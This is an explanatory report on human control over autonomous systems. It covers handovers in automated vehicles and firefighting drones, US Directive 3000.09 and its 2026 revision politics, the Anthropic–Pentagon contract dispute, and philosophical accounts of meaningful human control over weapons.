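Some machines reach a point where neither continuing nor stopping is safe. Myhre and colleagues think the automation should recognise the limits of what it can handle and stop before it crosses them, as a sensible human driver would. This relies heavily on the software's ability to detect its own limits, but the alternative is often to hand the problem to a person when stopping is no longer safe.

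### Handing over authority

Many accidents could start when control passes from one party to another. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone of the US border protection agency was flying near Nogales, Arizona, when the pilot's console froze. The pilot switched control to the neighbouring console, which had been running the camera. The same lever controlled the engine on one console and the camera's iris on the other. The pilot skipped the checklist for matching the levers, and switching consoles cut off the engine's fuel. The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but didn't know why, and turned off the ground transmitter so that the drone would start its lost-link routine and climb. Without engine power, the drone could not climb, and it crashed without injuring anyone.

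The pilot had authority over the aircraft throughout, but the design let control move to a console with the wrong settings, and the lost-link plan relied on a working engine. A simple software check could have blocked the switch until the levers matched.

Myhre and colleagues propose general rules for handovers involving a "digital driver", their term for a clearly bounded program that can take responsibility for a vehicle. A digital driver can take over only if a person or another digital driver offers it responsibility, and it may accept or refuse. Whoever handed the vehicle over may take it back at any time.

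In their example, a person drives a car from A to B, then offers control to a digital driver certified only for the stretch from B to C. The digital driver accepts, and near C it warns that its stretch is ending. If the person does not take over, it stops the car safely before C. They reject the car industry's "level 3", where the automation drives but a person has to be ready to take over when it gets into difficulty. In their scheme, at any time, one party has full responsibility.

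The right to take control back at any time is incomplete support for human authority, because nothing checks that the person taking over is ready. The program, by contrast, may refuse an offer of control that it cannot handle. HAVEit, a European project on highly automated cars, dealt with the related problem of the car handing over to the driver. The car gave up control only when it detected that the driver had taken over, for example by holding and turning the wheel. If the driver did not respond to its warnings, it brought itself to a safe stop. The project's researchers were especially worried about a driver who believed the car was driving while its software had recorded the driver as in charge.

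At the fire service, the same principle would apply to a change of shift. The outgoing operator would stay in charge until the incoming one had reviewed each drone's status and accepted it. During the handover, drops should require consent, since neither operator is likely to be watching closely enough to use a veto.

### Showing intentions and keeping records

An operator who can see only what a machine is doing now will always react too late, so the display also has to show what the machine will do next. Cummings and Mitchell gave most of their operators a timeline of each drone's next fifteen minutes, and the management-by-exception version added a yellow box before arming and a red one before firing. For a firefighting drone, the message should show where the drop will land, which heat source triggered it, how many seconds remain and what will happen if nobody responds.

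Giving operators more help can make their performance worse. One version of the simulation identified periods when the operator would be overloaded and recommended changes to the schedule. People who used it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people were in that group, so the evidence is weak, but the effect is plausible because each extra piece of advice on a screen competes for the operator's attention with more important warnings.

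After an accident, investigators will want to know who decided what. A useful log records what the drone's sensors picked up, what the software proposed, what appeared on the operator's screen and when, who was in charge, whether the link was working and how the operator responded. It has to distinguish an operator who approved a drop from one who let the window run out, because marking both as "authorised" hides the difference between consent and exception. The drone and the control station should each keep a copy and use the same clock, since investigators may be most interested in the moments when the two were out of contact.

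Suppose a drop injures a walker. The log records that the veto window opened at 14:03:10 and closed at 14:03:20, and that the operator was dealing with another drone until 14:03:22. Investigators can see from this that the operator had no chance to intervene. Without the entry about the other drone, the operator would appear to have ignored a ten-second warning.

Logging the machine's own reasoning is more difficult. In Williams and Scharre's volume, Keeley proposes building systems whose internal decisions people can audit and trace, partly for accountability. This is easier with software that follows written rules than with a large neural network, where even a complete record of the calculation may not give anyone a reason they can understand.

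### Matching responsibility to ability

A design can get each of these steps right and still leave the operator in an unfair position. In 2012 Frank Flemisch and other researchers on automated driving proposed checking the whole design against the rule that nobody should have more responsibility than their authority covers, or more authority than they have the ability to use. Ability here includes time, tools and staff as well as skill. Whoever has both the ability and the authority should have control, and whoever had more control should bear more of the responsibility. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues later connected these ideas to accountability and meaningful human control in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*.

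The fire operator with seven drones fails this test badly. The service holds the operator responsible for every drop and has given the operator authority to veto each one, but the operator can use the veto only one time in five. Under the rule, the service can correct either side of the mismatch. It could increase the operator's ability by running fewer drones, lengthening the window or requiring consent. It could also leave the design alone and accept responsibility for the drops itself. Someone who cares mainly about the walkers would prefer a change to the design, because shifting responsibility makes the arrangement fairer without making it safer.

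The HAVEit researchers made an exception to their own rule that a driver's authority should not exceed the driver's ability. In an emergency, the car could brake by itself because the driver would react too slowly, but the driver could still override it. The researchers accepted this because the law at the time required it.

Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021), in *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, find plenty of work on who should be accountable for autonomous systems but few methods for building accountability into them. Researchers at SINTEF, a Norwegian institute, have tried to develop such a method by starting the design from accountability. *A responsibility-centered approach to defining levels of automation* (2019) defines autonomy by who is responsible, not by which functions the machine performs. *Integrating accountability in the systems design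 of autonomous and remote-controlled operations* (2020) treats a system as autonomous when accountability moves from a person on the spot, such as a ship's captain, to someone remote, such as the creator of the control system. The paper builds a design method on this idea and applies it to an imaginary vessel that can run by itself or by remote control.

Myhre and colleagues, also at SINTEF, illustrate such an analysis with a car example. The designer describes the whole operation, lists every human and digital driver, and states which parts each is fit to handle. The designer then checks who is responsible at each step, looking for moments when nobody is or when the responsible party cannot carry that responsibility.

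For the fire drones, this method immediately identifies the veto window as a problem. If responsibility cannot be divided, either the operator or the software is in charge of the drop. An operator who can only object within ten seconds is hardly in charge, so the software must be, and under this scheme its manufacturer is legally liable. Myhre and colleagues admit that for road vehicles this conflicts with the existing convention that a responsible person must be able to control the vehicle at all times. A manufacturer might also object that it did not choose to give one operator seven drones. But the method makes the parties argue about this while they can still change the design, which is probably its main advantage over a scale of automation levels.

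### What the engineering cannot guarantee

The calculations above use averages, so they don't describe emergencies. If the wind changes and all seven drones need help at once, the last one waits two minutes before the operator turns to it. With four drones, the last one still waits a minute. The 20-second interaction time also comes from ordinary days. Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* argues that operators of more autonomous systems may intervene less often but face more complex and urgent decisions when they do. If a service improves its drones' software, neglect time may rise, which seems to allow more drones per person, but the few remaining interactions may become much longer.

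Designers also cannot make an operator think about each decision. They can provide time, a clear picture and a button, and the operator may still approve every drop within a second. A log would record how quickly the operator answered, but not whether a quick answer came from experience or habit. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can stay alert enough to supervise machines that work well.

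The people who run the system can undo careful design too. In a bad fire season, with two operators off sick, a manager may assign nine drones to the only operator left. The software could refuse to launch more than four, but a service under that pressure would probably ask the manufacturer to remove the limit.

Some errors would happen even if everyone followed the plan. A walker under thick trees may not show up on any camera, and even an operator with one drone to watch and a full minute to decide would then approve the drop.

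## The United States military position: human judgment by commanders and operators

The US military treats advance approval as a normal way to use a weapon. A commander decides whether to use it, against what kind of target, in what area and for how long, and an operator then activates it. In the US view, the commander and operator have exercised human judgment over the use of force even if nobody approves the individual strike.

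The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, explains the policy similarly. It interprets human judgment as involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and says this does not require manual control.

The Department of Defense sets out its rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a November 2012 version. The directive is internal policy, not a statute, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

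### Who selects the target

Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy tanks in a valley and has a small armed drone that can circle for half an hour. If an operator picks out four tanks on the video feed and sends the drone to attack them, the drone is semi-autonomous under the directive, because a person selected the targets. If the operator instead tells it to attack any tank of a certain model in the valley, it is an autonomous weapon system, because the drone selects which tanks to hit. The definitions state explicitly that an operator can select a particular formation of tanks as a target group, but not a model of tank.

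A homing missile such as the AMRAAM would normally count as semi-autonomous, even though nobody steers it after launch. The directive classifies it this way if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the missile's seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets the operator chose. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the weapon. If a crew fired the same missile into a crowded sky without choosing a particular aircraft, it would be harder to call the missile semi-autonomous.

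US policy permits autonomous weapons. A Defense Department directive regulates how the department designs, tests, approves and uses them. When the department released the 2023 version, Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for it, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to the trade outlet Breaking Defense.

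### What the weapon must allow people to do

The central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Commanders as well as operators may exercise this judgment, so it can come from someone who never sees the weapon's screen.

A second rule requires testing, training and doctrine to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time frame, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get new input from an operator before continuing. For example, if the commander has allowed attacks in the valley until 14:30 and the drone is still searching at 14:31, it must stop or get new input. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it cannot get that input and must stop.

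The American argument relies heavily on this rule, because a person's decision at 14:00 can govern what happens at 14:25 if the machine stays within set limits. But the limits can account only for changes that someone foresaw. If a line of refugees reaches the road beside the tanks at 14:20, the drone is still within its permitted time and area. The directive's reference to other constraints would have allowed the commander to forbid attacks near people on foot, but this would help only if the commander thought of it and the drone could recognise people on foot.

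The directive then sets three rules for the interface, so that operators can make informed decisions about targets:

- Trained operators must be able to understand it readily, for example because it clearly shows which actions are theirs and which are the system's.
- It must give transparent feedback on the system's status.
- It must provide clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off.

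Boeing's MCAS would have failed the first rule because the Lion Air pilots did not know the system existed. The three rules are sensible, but they set no numerical requirements, so a designer could satisfy all of them and still give an operator four seconds to stop an attack.

The directive does not require a human in the loop. Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, and the directive provides a procedure for approving such weapons. It does not always require a human on the loop either. Operator-supervised weapons, which a person can stop before they do unacceptable damage, are only one type of autonomous weapon in the directive, and the department may approve others. The department's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, do require the ability to deactivate an AI system that behaves in unintended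 ways. This is a design requirement, and someone must still notice the behaviour and reach the weapon in time.

The directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to exercise care and to follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. This fits a chain of command, in which several people contribute to one decision, but unlike the pilot-in-command rule, it doesn't identify a single accountable operator. After a bad strike, investigators would have to work out whether the commander set poor limits, the operator ignored them or the weapon failed to stay within them.

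### Senior review

The directive's force comes mainly from a review in which senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve development. The same officials must approve fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

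In the first review, officials check that the design can support appropriate human judgment, keep to its limits and account for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also want plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. To pass the second review, the interface, doctrine and training must have been shown to work, and engineers must be able to reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

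The valley drone would need this approval if it chose its own tanks. Four kinds of weapon do not:

| Exempt from senior review | An example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | A drone that attacks only the four tanks an operator picked |
| Supervised weapons defending bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew can stop it |
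| Supervised weapons defending deployed crewless vehicles or vessels | The same gun on a crewless ship |
| Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | A jammer that disrupts enemy radios |

The two defensive exemptions exist because defenders have so little time to respond. If ten missiles are approaching a ship, the crew may have only seconds for each, so approving every shot would leave the ship undefended. The crew decides beforehand to switch the gun to automatic and watches for mistakes. The same reasoning supports Auto GCAS.

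These exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. Equipment such as an aircraft can have a crew, so the limit does not rule out deaths. Exempt weapons must still follow the directive's other rules, including those on human judgment, testing and the interface.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or put a time limit on the waiver. Many programmes could plausibly qualify in a long war.

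The 2012 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 required senior review but, according to Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, did not explain how to get one. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version added "the mechanics to actually execute these review processes". It created a working group to advise on the reviews and a flow chart for deciding which weapons need them. A clear procedure makes it easier to stop a bad weapon or get a good one approved, which is why supporters and critics of these weapons interpret the change so differently.

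The 2012 definition, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, referred to a "human operator", while the 2023 definition uses only "operator". The glossary still defines an operator as a person, so the change did not allow software to supervise software.

### Why the policy avoids the word "loop"

Horowitz has since argued against describing the policy as keeping a human in the loop, because the phrase wrongly suggests that someone must be watching or approving at the moment of the strike. Armed forces have used homing weapons for decades without such supervision, and few people think that nobody was responsible for them. The phrase can also make a bad arrangement sound safe. Someone who approves two hundred targets a shift is in the loop for each of them, but may exercise less judgment than a commander who spends an hour deciding whether to send a single drone into a valley.

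The argument is persuasive about the phrase, since "loop" means little until someone specifies which decision is meant, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the policy. A rule that a person must approve each attack on human beings can be stated without mentioning loops, and the directive contains no such rule.

Some writers who accept the American view would also change the positive standard from meaningful human control to "meaningful human command." Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher on military autonomy, proposed such a change in 2023. Devitt compares a commander's orders to advance directives, in which patients tell doctors which treatments they would accept if they became unable to speak. A commander could likewise take time to deliberate, record what an autonomous weapon may do in stated circumstances, and remain responsible when it later acts faster than a person could follow.

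This describes the role of the valley drone's commander better than "control" does, and a written record would help investigators. But a patient's directive mostly binds the patient who wrote it, whereas the people at risk from a commander's directive never agreed to it. Also, when something unexpected happens, doctors interpret the patient's wishes, but in the valley the drone would have to interpret the commander's wishes.

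### The nuclear exception

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because a rule that covered only the launch order would not have protected a role like Stanislav Petrov's.

In October 2024 the Biden administration repeated the commitment in a framework on national security uses of AI, which prohibited removing the human from these actions. Congress added a statement of policy to the defence act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. These texts are weaker than a criminal law or an arms treaty, but much more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment".

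The usual reasons for a human veto easily justify the nuclear exception. Decisions to use nuclear weapons are very rare, a mistake could kill millions of people, and submarines that can survive a first strike make it less dangerous to wait. The nuclear rule shows that the government can commit itself to a definite minimum of human control when it wants to. But few battlefield decisions have all of these features, so the rule does not establish that every weapon needs a human in the loop.

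### How much judgment is appropriate?

Critics say the directive's main phrase has no clear meaning. The word "appropriate" lets the armed forces that want a weapon decide how much human judgment is enough. Soon after the 2023 reissue, Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch concluded that the policy could help autonomous weapons develop instead of adequately controlling their development. Human Rights Watch wants binding international law that would require meaningful human control over the use of force.

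A 2018 US government paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons argued that no fixed level of human judgment could suit every context, because the right level varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a weapon. For example, a rule strict enough for a drone hunting people in a town would stop a ship from defending itself against missiles, and a rule that suited the ship would be reckless in the town.

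That is a good argument against setting one level of human judgment for all weapons, but a poor one against setting any levels. The directive already treats some classes of weapon differently. For example, it accepts human supervision in place of senior review for local defence. US nuclear policy is stricter still. The department could add similar rules, such as requiring a person to approve each attack on people in a populated area while allowing broader permission against ships in open sea. Such rules would need exceptions, and an enemy who read them might exploit them. But without such rules, outsiders have little basis for concluding that a particular weapon allowed too little human judgment, and the directive does not require reviewers to publish their decisions or explain what they thought was appropriate.

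The directive's definition of a weapon system leaves another gap. Because the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, software that only recommends targets can fall outside it, even if an officer accepts nearly every recommendation. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The directive would then cover the earlier stages where judgments are now often made, such as when software ranks targets before anyone sees them.

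### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the debate shifted from the weapons to the AI models that might run them. On 9 January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Allowing only lawful uses restricts autonomous weapons less than it may appear to. The law of war applies to every weapon, but no US statute bans autonomous weapons in general, and the directive's requirements are policy that the department can change or partly waive. A supplier that agrees to any lawful use of its model therefore cannot rely on the current directive to limit how the model is used.

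Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". It labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

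Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about autonomous weapons than about who should decide how the military used Anthropic's models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule out such weapons permanently. Pentagon officials denied wanting weapons that worked without human involvement. They held that a private company should not be able to veto a lawful military operation, while Anthropic held that it should not have to supply a model for a use it considered unsafe.

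Both positions have some merit. Commanders who answer for an operation need to know that their equipment will work, and a supplier that could switch off a model in the middle of a battle would have power without military accountability. But the supplier may know better than anyone how its model fails. A supplier that excludes a use by contract before the work starts also isn't taking command of the operation, so the exclusion is very different from a hidden off switch.

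Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, attributes part of the difficulty in reaching agreement to the lack of a shared definition of "autonomous weapons". The directive has no category called "fully autonomous". Its definition of an autonomous weapon includes a ship's gun that shoots down missiles while the crew watches, though few people arguing about Anthropic's contract probably had such a gun in mind. Whether a ban covered all autonomous weapons or only unsupervised ones would matter greatly to the navy.

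### The June order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The earlier versions were more than ten years apart, and CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

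The memorandum gives the department little guidance on what the new text should contain. It requires the department to adopt AI deliberately and its AI systems to "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It does not use the phrase "human judgment", but it does require AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This goes further than the directive in one respect, because it concerns what people can do to a running system. But "as needed" leaves open whether the correction has to come before a strike or can come after it.

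Under its accountability clause, commanders and agency heads remain "responsible and accountable" for the obligations in that paragraph, which concern civil liberties, free speech and unlawful surveillance. The clause does not cover who is accountable when an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target.

The memorandum also, in effect, treats a supplier's power to intervene in an AI system as a threat to the chain of command. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that US personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

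Another provision of the order may have weakened the nuclear rule. It rescinds the Biden administration's main memorandum on AI and national security "and associated guidance". The October 2024 framework, which banned removing the human from nuclear decisions, was issued under that memorandum, so this written ban has probably been rescinded too, without a public replacement. This does not mean that the government wants to automate nuclear launch. The statement in the 2025 defence act is unaffected, and the order does not mention the 2022 commitment.

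Some members of Congress worried that the department would use the rewrite to loosen the rules. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. These are the right points to compare when a new text appears, because a revision could keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and still weaken it by cutting the tests that give it practical meaning.

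As of 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no public record of an updated directive, and the January 2023 version remained the latest public text. The department may have finished an update without releasing it, or it may be late.

### What Congress has proposed

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put the policy into law by approving a draft of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, with a section on autonomous weapons and military AI. The section would keep the requirement for appropriate human judgment and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

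The phrase is a little odd, because people normally exercise authority and bear responsibility. The draft's detailed requirements, which Liang lists, are clearer. Autonomous weapons would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them, and to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that make manual control possible
- give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets.

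The directive lets senior officials approve an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises, whereas the Senate text would require that people be able to supervise it. That is close to requiring a human on the loop, though it would not require approval of each strike. How strict the requirement would be depends on how lawyers read "allow". A weapon that people can supervise until it loses its radio link might or might not qualify. The recording requirement could also be hard to meet for weapons that use large neural networks.

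The draft would write the senior review into law, so the department could no longer abolish it by editing a directive. It would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, like those aviation authorities have long kept for aircraft. It would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected, although the department had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and was not trying to stop autonomous weapons.

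The draft would ban the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office describes a separate bill with a similar ban. A statute would be firmer than the 2022 commitment, but the Senate's ban is narrower because it doesn't cover information that reaches the president. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee left that ban out.

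The House Armed Services Committee told the Pentagon to update the directive itself and consider many of the same issues, but gave it more freedom over the details. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House text would go further in one respect by extending the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change". This would begin to close the gap for software that draws up target lists.

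The full House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier over the war in Iran, and House Republicans planned to attach a disputed voting bill to theirs. Neither dispute concerned autonomous weapons. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, was still asking Congress to include strong AI rules in the bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

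As of 5 December 2026, there was no public record that the Senate had passed its text, that the two chambers had agreed on a compromise, or that any of these provisions had become law. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists the House bill and its amendments but no final version.

The department has meanwhile set a timetable for using these weapons on a larger scale. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November on a new four-star command that will bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January and to have the command operating by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. Vincent's list of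 milestones includes career fields for robotics specialists and talks with Congress about buying equipment, but not a revised Directive 3000.09.

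## Meaningful human control: when an operator's authority counts as control

Under the US directive, a commander who decides in advance where, when and against what a weapon may act has exercised human judgment. Supporters of meaningful human control would first ask what the commander knew and whether anyone could still have changed the outcome. They hold that the authority to press a button is not enough unless the person's involvement is informed, timely and effective enough to make it fair to hold that person responsible.

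*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) uses an example from earlier writers. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. This person is in the loop for every shot but does not know what the weapon is firing at, or why.

### From a campaign phrase to three conditions

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on UK weapons policy. The paper set three requirements. The operator and the attack's planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a target was suggested, the aims of the mission and the likely effects. A person must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36 wanted this control over each attack, though it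 accepted that one attack could include several targets.

The person watching the light bulb meets the second requirement, so whether that person has meaningful control depends mostly on the first. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another campaign group, demanded that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that people have fought without full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Almost every weapon in history fails this standard, so it cannot show what is new about autonomous weapons.

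They looked instead at how armed forces already use weapons. A pilot firing at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers and may have only seconds to decide. A soldier entering a building may have a fraction of a second, although the commander who sent the squad had longer. Horowitz and Scharre thought that people were in control in both cases, and they derived three conditions from such examples:

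1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that their action is lawful.
3. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, give them effective control over its use.

The second condition makes "adequate information" easier to apply by giving it a purpose. An investigator can ask whether the operator knew enough to judge whether a particular attack was lawful. But Horowitz and Scharre assume that existing practice is mostly acceptable. If armed forces have long tolerated poor control over some weapon, a standard based on their practice will probably allow the same poor control.

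Supporters also disagree about what the standard adds to the law. Some see it as a way to make sure people can follow the existing law of war. Others want a separate rule, under which a weapon without meaningful human control would be illegal even if it struck only lawful targets. The Pope's argument that people should never delegate decisions about life fits the second view. Governments later had the same disagreement in Geneva.

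### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the best-known theory of the standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They began with the older question of when people are responsible for their actions. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that responsibility does not depend on being able to act differently. Suppose a learner steers a car to the right while an instructor sits beside her with a second set of controls. If she had tried to go left, the instructor would have forced the car right. The learner still steered the car, even though she could not have made it go anywhere else.

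Fischer and Ravizza say that a person has guidance control over an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to whole systems of people and machines, and propose two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

The first condition is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. If the drone has permission to attack tanks in a valley until 14:30 and refugees reach the road at 14:20, the commander has a strong reason to stop the attack. The arrangement fails the tracking condition if the drone carries on. It would pass, at least for this danger, if the drone could recognise people on foot and hold its fire, or if an observer could call off the attack in time.

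The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Signing a form is not enough if the signer had no way of knowing how the drone distinguishes tanks from tractors.

A system can meet one condition and fail the other. A commander who knew that the drone could not recognise people on foot, and sent it into a crowded valley anyway, would satisfy tracing, and investigators would know whom to hold responsible. But the drone would fail tracking because it could not respond to the best reason to stop. Conversely, a drone might reliably hold its fire near refugees even though nobody in the army or at the manufacturer understood its software well enough to say when it would fail. That drone would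 satisfy tracking, perhaps only until its next software update, but not tracing.

Control under these two conditions is broader than the ability to change what a machine is doing at a given moment, because a decision made months earlier can count. Neither condition requires a human in the loop or a stop button. The person who satisfies tracing need not be the operator and could be a designer or a commander. The theory therefore only partly supports giving the person at the console the final say.

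### From a theory to a design

An engineer cannot test directly whether a machine responds to moral reasons. In *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (2022), Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that a design team can look for instead. They discuss self-driving cars and hiring software, but the fire service's drones also illustrate the properties.

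- *The designers state which morally significant situations the system may handle.* The drones may drop retardant on a closed hillside but not near a footpath.
- *The people and the machine have suitable and compatible pictures of the situation.* If "clear" means "no walkers" to the operator and "no warm object larger than a dog" to the software, they will eventually misunderstand each other.
- *A person's responsibility matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.* This is close to the rule that Flemisch and other researchers proposed for automated driving.
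- *There are explicit links between what the machine does and the actions of people who know they are morally responsible.* The service should be able to connect each drop to the person who approved it, or to the person who set the rule that allowed it.

The first two properties mostly help with tracking and the last two with tracing. The four still don't define a passing standard, because nobody has said how compatible the two pictures of the situation must be. But a team could check all four before the first flight, and the fire operator with seven drones would clearly fail the third.

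### Two cases with twenty seconds

Two hypothetical weapons show how much this standard differs from counting human approvals. In the first, software proposes buildings to bomb, and none is bombed without an officer's approval. The officer sees only a location and an unexplained score, such as 0.91, for each building. The officer has 20 seconds to approve or reject each proposal, which adds up to 1,440 proposals in an eight-hour shift.

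This officer is in the loop for every strike but in much the same position as the person watching the light bulb. The officer doesn't know why the software chose the building or who is inside. If a family moved in last night and the software has no data on that, nothing in the arrangement can respond to the strongest reason not to strike, so tracking fails. The officer doesn't understand the software's errors either, so tracing also fails unless somebody else understands them and accepts responsibility for them.

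More time alone would not solve the problem. An officer would learn nothing from staring at 0.91 for 20 minutes, although that might be enough time to call a scout who could see the building. If the software were good enough to detect the family and withdraw the proposal by itself, the arrangement might meet the tracking condition, but the officer's approval would have contributed nothing to that.

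The second weapon is a gun that defends a warship against missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres a second will arrive 20 seconds after it appears on radar six kilometres away. The captain expects an attack and switches the gun to automatic for 15 minutes. The gun may fire only over a stretch of open sea that the navy has closed to aircraft and shipping, and only at fast objects that fly low and straight towards the ship. The crew watch and can switch it off, but nobody approves individual shots.

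This weapon may meet the standard for meaningful human control. The limits make the gun respond to the captain's two main reasons, to protect the crew and to avoid hitting anyone else. The captain has trained with the gun, knows what it tends to get wrong and expects to be held accountable for switching it on. According to Horowitz and Scharre, at least 30 countries have similar supervised defensive systems and have used them for decades with little controversy.

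A captain who sets a warship's gun to fire automatically keeps meaningful control only while the gun's limits fit the situation. In 2003 the US Patriot air-defence system mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, killing the pilots. The gun might make the same mistake if a friendly jet with a broken radio fled low towards the ship. The captain would also lose meaningful control by leaving the gun on automatic as the ship neared an airport, because the captain's judgment about the open sea would no longer cover what the gun might hit.

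### Different weapons, different control

If the warship's gun can be under meaningful human control without approvals, a single rule for every weapon looks like a mistake. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini reach this conclusion in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They propose that the required control should vary with the weapon and its use, but that people should always keep three roles. A person must help prevent a malfunction from becoming an indiscriminate attack. It must be possible to hold someone responsible under criminal law. Moral agents, which for now means people, must make the decisions that affect the lives and property of others.

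Amoroso and Tamburrini combine this with a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which resembles Sheridan's ten levels but concerns the choice of targets. It runs from a person who deliberates about the target before any attack, through approval and veto, to no human involvement. Because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave, they make the strictest levels of human control the default. Governments could allow less control only for exceptions listed in an international agreement.

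The default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control, whereas the US phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" lets the Pentagon decide what is enough. However, the scale ranks the officer who approves a score every 20 seconds above the crew who can only switch off their gun, although the crew have better control. The three roles have to correct for this, because a government that adopted the scale without them could satisfy it by employing people just to press buttons.

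Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who also ran the experiments on supervising several drones, doubts that human control at the last moment is worth requiring. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?* (2019), she argues that people should instead do their work before the attack, by certifying that the target is right and showing through rigorous testing that the weapon can strike it reliably. A tired person with poor information and a few seconds to decide may well make worse choices than a tested machine, and requiring that person's approval would then lead to more civilian deaths.

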